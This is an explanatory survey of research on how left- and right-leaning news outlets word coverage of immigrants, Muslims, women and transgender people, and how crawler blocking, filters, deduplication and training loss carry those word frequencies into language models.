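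The example for "youth" and "radicals" shows how small such a difference can be in an actual sentence. A left-leaning article said that the Islamic State had lured hundreds of French youths to the war in Syria and Iraq. A right-leaning one described a threat from hundreds of French Islamic radicals who had gone to Syria and come home. Both sentences contain "Islamic", "French" and "threat", so a program that counted words near "Islamic" would hardly distinguish them. But the travellers sound like victims of recruitment in the first sentence and dangerous in the second.

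The article selection also limits what the study can show about Muslims in general. Every article had to mention Syria and either refugees, migrants or displaced people, and all were published during a war in which the Islamic State was fighting. Stories about Muslim doctors or mosque fundraisers would rarely have met that condition, so the study can't show whether left- or right-leaning outlets run more of them.

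In *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022) used a much broader collection, also from Common Crawl, of 520,798 articles on all subjects that 47 American outlets published between 2010 and 2021. They used AllSides ratings to classify 19 outlets as liberal, 10 as neutral and 18 as conservative, and applied the WEAT to each camp's articles. The religion test measures whether words for Islam are closer to unpleasant words than words for Christianity are. The gender test measures whether words for women are closer to family words, and words for men to career words. Both scores run from −2 to 2.

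They repeated everything with four kinds of embedding, to find out which could be trusted:

| Embedding method | Agreement with people on word similarity | Gender gap | Religion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, trained from scratch | −0.03 to 0.07 | +0.38 | −0.60 |
| BERT, trained further on the articles | 0.25 to 0.34 | +0.40 | −0.43 |
| Frequency-agnostic, trained from scratch | 0.51 to 0.57 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
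| BERT, averaged over each word's contexts | 0.64 to 0.77 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Each gap is the conservative score minus the liberal score, so a positive number means the stereotype was stronger in conservative outlets. The second column gives the correlation between the embeddings' similarity scores and people's judgements of which words are alike, across two standard tests and both sets of outlets.

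The four methods give conflicting results on religion. Two showed liberal outlets associating Islam with unpleasant words much more strongly than conservative outlets did. The other two, whose embeddings best matched human judgments of word meaning, showed almost no gap.

Spliethöver and colleagues read the table differently. Research in psychology had led them to expect more social bias in conservative text, so they counted a large gap in that direction as a sign that a method was accurate. The same numbers therefore can't be used to test whether the gap exists. If liberal and conservative outlets wrote about Islam in the same way, the most accurate method would appear inaccurate. They considered that their expectation might be wrong, but thought this unlikely after reading samples of the articles.

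They may still be right, because the averaged BERT embeddings have their own weakness. BERT was pretrained on a large body of general text before it processed these articles, and that pretraining could blur real differences between left- and right-leaning outlets. But it doesn't explain why the frequency-agnostic embeddings, which were trained from scratch, also showed almost no gap on religion.

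They suggested that word2vec failed because it had too little text, but something else about the training probably went wrong. In the HuffPost and Breitbart comparison, Spinde and colleagues trained word2vec on fewer articles per side, and it scored between 0.57 and 0.71 on the same two tests.

Liberal and conservative outlets had almost the same positive score with either of the better methods (1.17 and 1.18 with one, 0.48 and 0.52 with the other). Articles on both sides placed Islam closer to unpleasant words than they placed Christianity. This could easily come from war reporting, which both sides publish, and it makes partisan outlets look more alike than the refugee study would suggest. Spinde and colleagues also checked the word "Islam" in HuffPost and Breitbart, and they didn't include it among the few words they singled out as noticeably different.

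None of these studies counts the words that appear next to "Muslims" in each outlet, which would be the most direct test.

### Women

The clearest partisan difference in vocabulary about women comes from abortion coverage, though much of the distinctive language doesn't mention women. In 7,541 such articles, D'Alonzo and Tegmark found that left-leaning outlets preferred "fetus" and right-leaning outlets "unborn babies". The left wrote "termination" where the right wrote "infanticide", and "anti choice" where the right wrote "pro life". Some phrases had no obvious counterpart, such as "reproductive rights" on the left and "religious liberty" on the right.

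Both vocabularies are argumentative. "Infanticide" is an accusation of killing a child, and "anti choice" is a label for opponents based on what they want to take away, which few of them would use for themselves. Spinde and colleagues also found that "abortion" was among the few words that appeared in noticeably different contexts in HuffPost and Breitbart.

A program that searches for the word "women" can easily miss sentences about "unborn babies", which may concern pregnancy without naming the pregnant person. If the program did catch the abortion stories, researchers might mistake a difference about abortion policy for a difference in attitudes to women.

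Outside abortion, the main evidence is the gender test by Spliethöver and colleagues. All four methods showed a stronger link between women and family in conservative outlets than in liberal ones, a more consistent result than for religion. But the gap ranged from 0.04 to 0.40, and the two largest gaps again came from the methods that least matched human judgments of word meaning. With the averaged BERT embeddings, the stereotype was nearly as strong in liberal outlets (0.33) as in conservative ones (0.37).

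A fixed list of career and family words will also miss a lot. Spliethöver and colleagues open with two articles they considered potentially biased in different ways. One, from the conservative *Western Journal*, urged parents to teach daughters "biblical womanhood" and to pull up the "weeds of feminism". In the other, from HuffPost, a woman who had left her marriage after falling in love with a woman described relationships between women as free of predetermined roles. The first article praises women who follow a traditional role and the second makes a sweeping generalisation about couples, but neither calls women anything unpleasant.

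Some differences in how news outlets present women are visual, so a model trained on transcripts would not learn them. Dietrich, Ko and Shiran (2026), in *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility*, used facial recognition on 695,464 segments from CNN and Fox News between 2011 and 2021 and found that congresswomen appeared disproportionately in split-screen shots, usually beside a male colleague. In experiments, still images of those shots lowered viewers' ratings of a congresswoman's competence but had no similar effect for congressmen.

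### Transgender people

There is much less evidence about transgender people than about the other groups. The most direct comparison is a master's thesis, *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* (Inman, 2025), which covers tweets from four outlets. Inman used a language model to score how similar in meaning each tweet was to the sentence "Transgender people are harmful to society", and counted every tweet that scored above 0.38.

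| Outlet | Tweets | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 31,716 | 141 | 0.44% |
| The Gateway Pundit | 19,458 | 70 | 0.36% |
| The New York Times | 18,868 | 20 | 0.11% |
| The Guardian | 12,513 | 10 | 0.08% |

Together, the two right-leaning outlets had matches at about 4.3 times the rate of the two left-leaning ones. Treating every tweet as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.9 to 6.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each right-leaning outlet also had far more matches with a similarity above 0.5 than the *New York Times*, which had three, or the *Guardian*, which had none.

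The meaning of the matches is less certain. The similarity model occasionally gives fairly high scores to pairs of sentences on the same topic with opposite meanings, though Inman describes such false positives as rare. A *New York Times* tweet in support of transgender people scored 0.59, apparently because it contained the word "harmful". One *Gateway Pundit* match simply reported that the British tennis association had barred transgender women from most women's tournaments. The shares are also of all tweets, not just those about transgender people, so an outlet that covered the subject four times as often in the same tone would have about four times the rate of matches.

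Inman then had a second language model summarise each outlet's matches. For Fox News, the model produced themes about restrooms, military service, women's sports and whether transgender women are women. For the *Gateway Pundit*, it emphasised violence by transgender people. The outlet's tweets support that summary, including one about a transgender "vampire" who assaulted a disabled child. Surprisingly, the model also listed discrimination against transgender people as a theme for the *Gateway Pundit*.

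Left-leaning vocabulary appears very little in these results. There were only 30 matches from the two outlets, and one of the *New York Times* summaries was about a single event in South Korea. This is because the target sentence was hostile. A search for "Society is harmful to transgender people" would probably have found far more tweets from the left, but Inman did not run one. The thesis therefore shows where one hostile idea appears more often, not how left-leaning outlets usually write about transgender people.

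Caporusso (2025) applied word embeddings and sentiment analysis to Slovene media with left-wing, centrist and right-wing audiences, but studied LGBTQIA+ people as a single community. Mokhberian and colleagues cite an analysis of US Senate speeches from 1988 to 2012, in which Republicans used more purity words than Democrats when discussing the word "gay". Neither study can replace a count of the words that news outlets put next to "transgender".

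### Differences within each side

Dividing outlets into left and right hides large differences within each side. In D'Alonzo and Tegmark's counts for Black Lives Matter coverage, PJ Media, on the right, used "riots" 0.97 times per article, five times as often as Breitbart and eight times as often as Fox News. The *Washington Post* used it 0.07 times and the *New York Times* 0.02. CounterPunch, a left-leaning site, used it 0.37 times, more than Breitbart or Fox, though that figure has a wide margin of error.

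"Protests", the word the left preferred, was common on the right as well. Breitbart used it 1.02 times per article, almost three times as often as the *New York Times*, presumably because it wrote more about the protests in each article. But it used "protests" five times as often as "riots", so training data drawn from Breitbart would contain both words, with the milder one appearing more often.

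An outlet's wording on one subject is a decent guide to its wording on another. Outlets' positions on Black Lives Matter correlated at 0.90 with their positions on abortion and at 0.78 with their positions on immigration. One exception was the *American Conservative*, which was clearly on the right on abortion and immigration but on the left on foreign military intervention, so averaging over topics made it look neutral.

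Mockery can put an outlet on the wrong side of a left-right scale based on word frequency. D'Alonzo and Tegmark use the term "nutpicking" for presenting an opponent's silliest-sounding statements as typical. Breitbart used "defund the police" more often than Fox News did, presumably to ridicule it, and this pulled Breitbart towards the left. The socialist magazine *Jacobin* landed on the right because it used "socialism" so often, approvingly, while right-leaning outlets used the word as an insult.

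Television programmes vary in the same way. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the slant of news from six American stations on a scale from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). On Fox News, *Hannity* averaged 84.6 and *Special Report* 68.1. On MSNBC, *The Rachel Maddow Show* averaged 30.5 and *Morning Joe* 40.0.

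Dutta and colleagues also found that Fox was further from the midpoint than MSNBC on every topic examined, including immigration and abortion. Over 90% of Fox episodes had a clear conservative slant, while about 55% of MSNBC's and 30% of CNN's had a clear liberal one. Human raters agreed well with the scores, and four other language models gave similar results. However, the asymmetry depends on what the models count as neutral. The three broadcast networks scored within half a point of 50, which suggests that the models treat their style as neutral.

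### Negative words on both sides

Left-leaning articles about refugees use a lot of grim language. The left-leaning answers in the refugee study included "mass killings", "enslavement and rape", "victims of war" and "Stop ISIS terrorists now", which describe what other people did to refugees. The right-leaning answers included "killing innocent Americans" and "migrant attacks", which describe what refugees supposedly did or might do. Counting the words that appear near "refugees" would miss this difference, because "killing" would turn up on both sides.

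Words for prejudice create the same ambiguity. Rozado, describing work with Musa al-Gharbi and Jamin Halberstadt, reports that words for prejudice based on ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation and religion became more common between 1970 and 2019 in 27 million articles from 47 American outlets. An article that accuses an employer of sexism puts a negative word near "women" while taking the women's side. A column that complains about exaggerated accusations of sexism puts the same word near "women". As such words spread, the text around these groups can become more negative without any increase in hostility towards them.

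*Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms* compares embeddings trained separately on equal-sized collections of articles from each outlet. It reports that left-leaning and right-leaning outlets both tended to associate their own political side with positive words and the other side with negative ones. The terms tested were political labels, parties and politicians, so the result doesn't show how outlets write about immigrants or Muslims.

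In a study of six television stations, Dutta and colleagues found that MSNBC and CNN attacked Republicans more than they supported Democratic positions, while Fox supported Republican positions more than it attacked Democratic ones. Fox was still more negative about Democrats than MSNBC or CNN were about Republicans, and it used the most inflammatory language of the six.

Sometimes both sides use the same word and differ only in tone. For the *Bridging Dictionary* (2024), Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues collected 4.7 million tweets each from Republican and Democratic users around the 2020 election. They selected 796 terms that were common on both sides but differed in frequency or sentiment. A study that compared only frequencies would have missed the terms that differed only in sentiment. An editor set the cut-offs by hand, so the number of terms is a poor measure of how far apart the parties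 are.

### Changes over time and the effect of events

The current party difference over immigration is fairly recent. *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches* (Card, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that speeches by members of Congress and presidents became much more favourable to immigrants from the 1940s onwards, but that Republicans became steadily less favourable relative to Democrats over the past 50 years. The two parties also came to use different frames, such as families on the positive side and crime on the negative side. A later summary of the results, *Immigrants and their children assimilate into US society and the US economy*, also reports that both parties were mostly, and equally, negative before about 1945.

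Speeches are an imperfect guide to news coverage, since a politician's vocabulary may reach newspapers late or only in quotations. The history still matters for a corpus that includes old documents, because a hostile sentence about immigrants from the 1920s could have come from either party, and today's labels wouldn't help classify it.

Spliethöver and colleagues repeated their tests on news text year by year with the averaged BERT embeddings. Between 2010 and 2021, the gender stereotype stayed roughly level or fell slightly, while the negative association with Islam rose. Conservative outlets generally scored higher than liberal ones on both tests, but the differences were small.

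Television channels respond differently to presidential elections. MSNBC moved left, from an average score of 46.1 in 2013–2016 to 34.3 in 2017–2020, while Fox moved right, from 68.6 to 74.9. A sample of MSNBC transcripts from 2014 would therefore look far less partisan than one from 2018. After Joe Biden's election in 2020, MSNBC and CNN moved back towards the centre for a while, but Fox didn't. When the Supreme Court ended federal protection for abortion in 2022, MSNBC moved 5.9 points to the left and CNN 4.1.

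The number of refugee articles also rose and fell at similar times across the political spectrum, so left- and right-leaning outlets seem to have been reacting to the same news. Sentiment was lower in right-leaning articles in four of the five periods that Chen and colleagues compared. The exception was January 2016 to July 2017, which covers Trump's first election campaign and early months in office, when one might expect the widest gap. Offensive language rose sharply only in right-leaning outlets, and only after October 2019. The offensive-language detector was trained on posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network, so it may have misjudged some news writing.

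Matches in Inman's search rose at both right-leaning outlets between March and May 2024, with no similar rise at the *New York Times* or the *Guardian*. Events may have prompted those stories, but the two left-leaning outlets either ignored the events or wrote about them in words the search didn't pick up.

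## How partisan pages enter a corpus and what filters remove

A small right-leaning site might publish a column about immigrants while a large left-leaning newspaper publishes a report on the same subject. Before either page can enter a training corpus, a crawler has to find and download it, which the site's owner may forbid. The corpus builder then filters pages by language, quality and offensive words, deletes duplicates, and decides how often to use what is left. Each of these steps can change the balance between the two sites, even if nobody looks at their politics.

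### How a crawler chooses pages

Common Crawl keeps a database of known web addresses, about 25 billion of them in August 2023, and each monthly crawl covers three to five billion. It chooses them mainly by harmonic centrality, which measures how easily other sites' links lead to a given site. The standard formula for a site x is:

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the fewest links it takes to get from another site y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, and a site two links away adds ½. If 20,000 sites link to the newspaper and 200 link to the small site, the newspaper gets a hundred times as many points from direct links. Common Crawl's staff told Baack that the score affects both whether the crawler visits a site and how many of its pages it takes.

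Common Crawl's formula gives a critic's link the same value as an admirer's, so an outlet could get more of its pages crawled by angering people into linking to it. Baack warns that the formula also makes the sites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. If the only links to a page are on Facebook, which blocks the crawler, Common Crawl will never find the page.

### Which sites block AI crawlers

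Site owners can use a text file called robots.txt to ask some or all crawlers to stay away from certain pages. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites research in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeyed it too.

Blocking became common after August 2023, when OpenAI explained how to exclude its crawler, GPTBot. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured the change for the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training data. They checked the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and counted a site as restricted if it completely barred at least one of a set of crawlers run by AI companies and web archives. Restricted sites accounted for about 1% of the three corpora's tokens in mid-2023 and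 5–7% in April 2024. For news sites among the largest sources, the restricted share of tokens rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year.

A new block only stops a crawler from collecting pages from then on, so existing copies of the corpora still contain text from outlets that now block crawlers. Corpus builders often combine crawls going back several years. Publishers can also ask for the removal of old pages, as the *New York Times* did with Common Crawl. If they don't, a model may learn a blocked outlet's vocabulary mostly from its older articles.

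Blocking also affects some companies more than others. Sites that barred OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens from C4's largest sources, while sites that barred Common Crawl supplied 13.3%. Some publishers make an exception for a company that pays them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers and barred others. Licensing can therefore put an outlet's new articles in one company's corpus but not in a competitor's.

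### Access by political leaning

PSG Consulting's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026) is a press release about a study of 27 AI crawlers and 153 American news and political outlets. The study sorted the outlets by their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. Center-left outlets were the most restrictive, with less than 40% of their content open to the crawlers, while far-right sites were nearly 80% open. For the seven crawlers the study treated as most important, the median center-left outlet blocked all access and the median conservative or far-right outlet blocked none.

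Political consultancies produced the study. Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm in Washington, did the research for PSG Consulting, run by the campaign strategist Page Gardner, and for an organisation that Gardner founded. Gardner presented the results as a reason to regulate AI. This background makes independent measurements more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the counts, which anyone can check by reading the sites' robots.txt files.

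Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined 3,668 outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check and found that 19.6% of left-leaning outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Neutral outlets blocked it most often, at 58.0%.

The difference between left and right disappeared when sites were sorted by audience. About 15,200 websites were scored by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared links to them on Twitter. GPTBot was blocked by 7.3% of the sites with strongly Democratic audiences, 7.0% of those with strongly Republican audiences, and 18.5% of those in between. The two results may be compatible, because many center-left newspapers probably have audiences mixed enough to fall in the middle group, and the list sorted by audience includes many sites that are not news outlets.

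Reliable sites also seem more likely to block AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. These labels also come from Media Bias/Fact Check, and the reputable group includes outlets slightly left and right of center.

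A site can also program its server to refuse a crawler, whatever its robots.txt file contains. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to refuse. For that crawler, the difference in robots.txt files is larger than the difference in access. The PSG figures and those from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could also overstate the difference in access, to the extent that they are based on robots.txt alone.

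A group of sites' share of a corpus also depends on how many pages it has, not just on how many of its sites allow crawling. Suppose that center-left newspapers have 10 million pages and far-right sites have 1 million. If 40% of the newspaper pages and 80% of the far-right pages are open to crawlers, a crawler could collect 4 million newspaper pages and 800,000 far-right ones. Blocking would have doubled the far-right sites' weight relative to the newspapers, but the newspapers would still supply five times as many pages.

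The PSG report counted crawler permissions, so it can't show what language models trained on. Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI* nevertheless cites it for the claim that they train disproportionately on biased and right-leaning material. An average over 27 crawlers is also a poor guide to any one corpus. For a corpus made from Common Crawl, only CCBot's permission matters.

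### Partisan sites in C4 and FineWeb

In April 2023, the *Washington Post* published a ranking of the websites in C4. Five of the top ten were news outlets: the *New York Times* (4th), the *Los Angeles Times* (6th), the *Guardian* (7th), *Forbes* (8th) and HuffPost (9th). The Russian state outlet RT was 65th, Breitbart was 159th, and VDARE, an anti-immigration site associated with white supremacy, was 993rd.

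The biggest news sources in C4 therefore include several left-leaning outlets, while a leading right-leaning one ranks much lower. This doesn't contradict the studies of blocking, because C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, more than four years before GPTBot was announced. The ranking doesn't add up each side's text, so hundreds of small sites could outweigh one big newspaper. C4 draws on nearly 16 million domains, so even a high rank can mean a small share. The programmer Willison (2023) found his own blog in 106,649th place, with 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001% of the total.

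Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings to estimate the share of hyperpartisan text in FineWeb, a cleaned English version of Common Crawl. The right-leaning share grew from 19.3% in the 2020 release to 24.8% in the 2025 release, and the left-leaning share grew from 18.9% to 22.4%. These are presumably shares of the text from rated sources, since most web pages aren't news. By these estimates, the two sides supply similar amounts of text, even though they differ widely in how often they block GPTBot.

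The growth figures are less reliable. Measured by audience, hyperpartisan text as a whole rose only from 27.7% to 31.0%. Elsewhere in the same paper, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give increases since 2023 of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right, which reverses the order of the two sides. All of the figures show partisan text increasing, but they differ on how much and on which side grew more. The researchers don't claim that blocking caused the change.

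They also checked which words appear with demographic terms in this text. They drew five million sentences each from FineWeb pages with strongly left-leaning, strongly right-leaning and balanced audiences, and looked for words that shared a sentence with each term more often than in the balanced sample. Their examples include all four groups except for the plural forms:

| Term | Left-leaning audience | Right-leaning audience |
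|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | Republicans, border, detention | illegal, border, Trump |
| Muslim | Hindu, United, Americans | Islamic, world, Brotherhood |
| Transgender | people, LGBTQ, rights | children, women, school |
| Woman | Black, white, trans | God, abortion, man |

"Illegal" appears with "immigrant" on right-leaning sites, as it does in studies of news outlets, so that difference remains after crawling and filtering. The row for "transgender" suggests that left-leaning sites write about rights while right-leaning sites write about children and schools, so they differ in topic as much as in tone.

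However, some of these sites are not political. The most typical word pairs on the left included "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the American medical research agency, while those on the right included "Jesus" with "God". Universities and churches evidently count as hyperpartisan if nearly everyone who shares their links votes the same way. "Woman" may therefore appear with "God" because of sermons rather than political coverage.

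### Filters, duplicates and weights

Corpus builders discard most of what a crawler collects. The English part of C4's source crawl held 1.4 trillion tokens. C4's rules delete any line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in a punctuation mark, and any page with fewer than five sentences. They also delete any page to which a language detector assigns less than a 99% probability of being in English. Dodge and colleagues counted 198 billion tokens left after these and similar rules, before the builders removed pages for offensive words. Such rules probably favour edited articles over comment threads, where people write fragments and leave out full stops.

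Many builders add a quality classifier, a program that learns to tell a trusted set of pages from ordinary web text and keeps whatever resembles the trusted set. For the Common Crawl portion of The Pile, the trusted set was pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. Baack objects that Reddit's users are mostly white and male. If they shared more articles from one political side, the classifier could keep more pages written in that side's style, even though it doesn't check a page's politics.

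RefinedWeb avoided such classifiers. It blocked 4.6 million web addresses using a list that the University of Toulouse maintains, mainly for schools, and a system that scores the words in an address. These filters targeted only adult content, so they would not remove an ordinary partisan site.

Deduplication removes exact copies of a text and sometimes near-copies. If 50 newspapers print the same Associated Press story about a border bill, a strict program keeps one copy. It also keeps a column that appears on only one site. Deduplication should therefore reduce the share of wire stories and raise the share of each outlet's own writing, which is probably more partisan.

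Builders then set sampling weights, which determine how often training uses each source. Common Crawl supplied 82% of the raw tokens for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT, but only 60% of the training mix. The rest came from books, Wikipedia and a collection of web pages called WebText2. By these figures, a token from the other sources counted on average about three times as much as a token from Common Crawl, so moving a news site from the crawl to WebText2 would increase its influence even if its text stayed the same.

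### What blocklists remove

C4's builders also deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene phrases. It includes slurs and pornographic terms, but also the word "sex", so the filter would delete an article about sex discrimination.

Dodge and colleagues recreated C4 without its blocklist to see what the filter had removed. The blocklist deleted about 30 million pages, which made up 8% of the total but held 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens each, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. A long page has more chances to contain a forbidden word, so a long investigation of sexual abuse is more likely to be deleted than a short hostile post that avoids the listed words.

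In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters, while other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Dodge and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to measure which groups were mentioned disproportionately often in deleted pages. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored higher than words for racial and ethnic groups. The researchers also read a small sample of the deleted pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most pages in that sample were ones the builders wanted to remove, but the rest were ordinary writing, some of it about same-sex marriage.

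The blocklist also removed pages in some dialects far more often than others. A classifier trained on tweets sorted the pages by the variety of English they most resembled. The blocklist removed 42% of pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. A page's dialect is an imperfect guide to its author's background, and the classifier may work less well on web pages than on tweets.

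These deletions can change a group's associations even if nobody adds hostile text. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages about a group, 400 written by its members and 600 by other people. "Criminal" appears in 2% of the members' pages and 10% of the other pages, or 6.8% of all pages. Now suppose a blocklist removes 42% of the members' pages and 6% of the others, because members use slurs among themselves or write more openly about sex. If the remaining pages in each set use "criminal" at the same rate as before, the members' share of the pages falls from 40% to 29%, and the share of all pages containing "criminal" rises to 7.7%.

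Blocklists can also have the opposite effect, since they delete hostile pages that contain slurs. The net effect depends on who uses the listed words more. A blocklist may still miss hostility in politer language, such as a page that calls immigrants an invading army but contains no listed word.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found some evidence in *Data Caricatures* that outsiders' versions of a group's language survive filtering. Three native speakers of African American English read pages from C4 that a classifier had picked out as resembling it. They judged 51% of the pages that did contain its features unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a human, and others were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect. Because the 51% describes C4 after filtering, it doesn't show how much of the problem the blocklist caused.

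Newer filters have a similar bias. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to keep pages in White mainstream English than pages in African American English. They also found that the blocklist had removed many pages that their readers considered stereotypical, as it should, but this finding is weak because the readers agreed about stereotypes no more often than chance would predict.

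### How filters affect mentions of women

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 crawl, and matched the people named in them to a database with each person's gender and origin. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of named people. They reported results separately for people of Western and postcolonial origin; combining the two gives these figures:

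| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share of remaining mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.5% |
| C4's word list | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| List of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 21.4% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 21.5% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| The Pile's profanity classifier | 0.2% | 0.8% | 21.4% |
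| Quality: similar to Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Quality: similar to Reddit links | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise that the word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically make women less visible. The direction is consistent, but the effect is small, and even C4's word list lowers women's share of mentions by only about 0.3 percentage points. The two quality filters raise that share, the stricter one by more than three points. A builder who used both kinds of filter could easily end up with a larger share of mentions of women than in the raw crawl.

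The test probably understates the effect of C4's word list, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed single sentences, whereas C4's builders removed whole pages. They also counted named individuals, such as politicians and actors, rather than words like "women" or "Muslims", so the table can't show what happens to text about a group in general.

The kind of text that filters remove may matter more than the amount. Among Western women, the occupation that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed most often was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common before filtering. For men, the removed occupations were similar to those in the unfiltered text. Removing the sentences about female pornographic actors makes women slightly rarer in the corpus but should also weaken the association between women and pornography. Whether that is a loss depends on whether one cares more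 about how often women appear or the contexts in which they appear.

Quality filters are a poor substitute for toxicity filters. The quality filter based on Wikipedia kept over 90% of the sentences that the toxicity filters had flagged as harmful, and the one based on Reddit links kept 69%. A well-written hostile essay can look more like an encyclopedia article than a friendly but badly spelled forum post does.

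### The case for keeping some toxic text

Some researchers think dataset builders should leave part of the toxic text in. A model trained without any hate speech may be bad at recognising it, and Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier research in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at detecting toxicity. Baack suggests that if keeping some toxic text works better, builders should label problematic pages instead of deleting them.

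In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on different mixtures of clean web text and toxic posts. A larger share of toxic posts made the base models' writing more toxic, but it also made their internal representation of toxicity overlap less with unrelated ideas. This made it easier to reduce toxicity afterwards by adjusting the models' internal activations as they generated text, with less damage to their other abilities.

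The result is a good reason not to assume that the cleanest corpus always gives the best-behaved model. But it depends on the later correction, and a developer who released the base model without it would release a more toxic model. The result also concerns open abuse. The phrase "illegal immigrants" in a news report is not toxic in this sense, so a correction aimed at toxicity could leave the association between the two words in place.

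## How training turns word counts into predictions

Filtering and weighting determine which sentences a model trains on. Training then adjusts the model to make its predictions fit those sentences as well as possible. Because of the formula used to measure this fit, word frequencies in the corpus should reappear in the model's predictions, at least under ideal conditions.

### Prediction error and word frequencies

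A model's error on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to that word. If it gave the correct word a probability of 50%, the error is 0.69, and if it gave it 1%, the error is 4.6. Training tries to make the average error as small as possible. This average is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens in the corpus, xₜ is the token at position t, and q is the probability the model assigns to xₜ given the tokens before it.

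Suppose the words "Most of the immigrants were" occur n times in a corpus, and some word w comes next in a share p(w) of those cases. The average error at that point is:

−Σ p(w) log q(w) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [ p(w) / q(w) ]

The first term on the right depends only on the corpus, so training can't change it. The second term is never negative and is zero only when q(w) equals p(w) for every word. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its corpus.

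In the invented corpora, "illegal" appears in 10% of the right-leaning sentences that contain "immigrants" and 1.5% of the left-leaning ones. For simplicity, suppose each sentence has one blank, and "illegal" fills it at those rates. A developer mixes left-leaning and right-leaning sentences three to one, using 6,000 left-leaning sentences, 90 of them with "illegal", and 2,000 right-leaning sentences, 200 of them with "illegal". In the mixture, "illegal" fills 290 of the 8,000 blanks, or about 3.6%.

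A model that can't tell the two sources apart does best by predicting "illegal" with a probability of 3.6% every time. Its average loss is then 0.156, if the loss counts only whether the word is "illegal" or something else. Predicting 1.5% every time would raise the loss to 0.167, and predicting 10% would raise it to 0.185. The best prediction depends on the mix of sources, and would be 5.75% with equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text.

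In practice, models don't match the word frequencies in their training corpus exactly. Most long passages occur only once, so an exact match would require memorising the whole text. Models instead apply what they learn from one context to similar ones, so sentences about refugees or migrants can affect predictions about immigrants.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) gives "illegal" and "immigrants" the same score whichever comes first, but a next-word model's predictions also depend on word order. From the phrase "illegal immigrants", the model learns to predict "immigrants" after "illegal", not "illegal" after "immigrants". A high PMI score can therefore correspond to a strong prediction in one direction and a weak one in the other.

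### What a neutral prompt can hide

A model can improve on predicting 3.6% everywhere if it recognises the source's style from earlier phrases such as "pro life" or "anti choice". If it predicts 10% in right-leaning text and 1.5% in left-leaning text, its average loss is 0.140, about a tenth lower than the best single prediction can achieve. Training therefore favours recognising partisan styles, even though nobody has labelled any page as left or right.

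When the clues are uncertain, the best prediction is a weighted average:

q(illegal | prompt) = P(right | prompt) × 10% + P(left | prompt) × 1.5%

With no clues in the prompt, the probability that the source is right-leaning is 25%, and the formula again gives 3.6%. If the prompt contains a phrase nine times as common in right-leaning text, the odds of a right-leaning source rise from 1:3 to 9:3, a probability of 75%, and the prediction rises to 7.9%.

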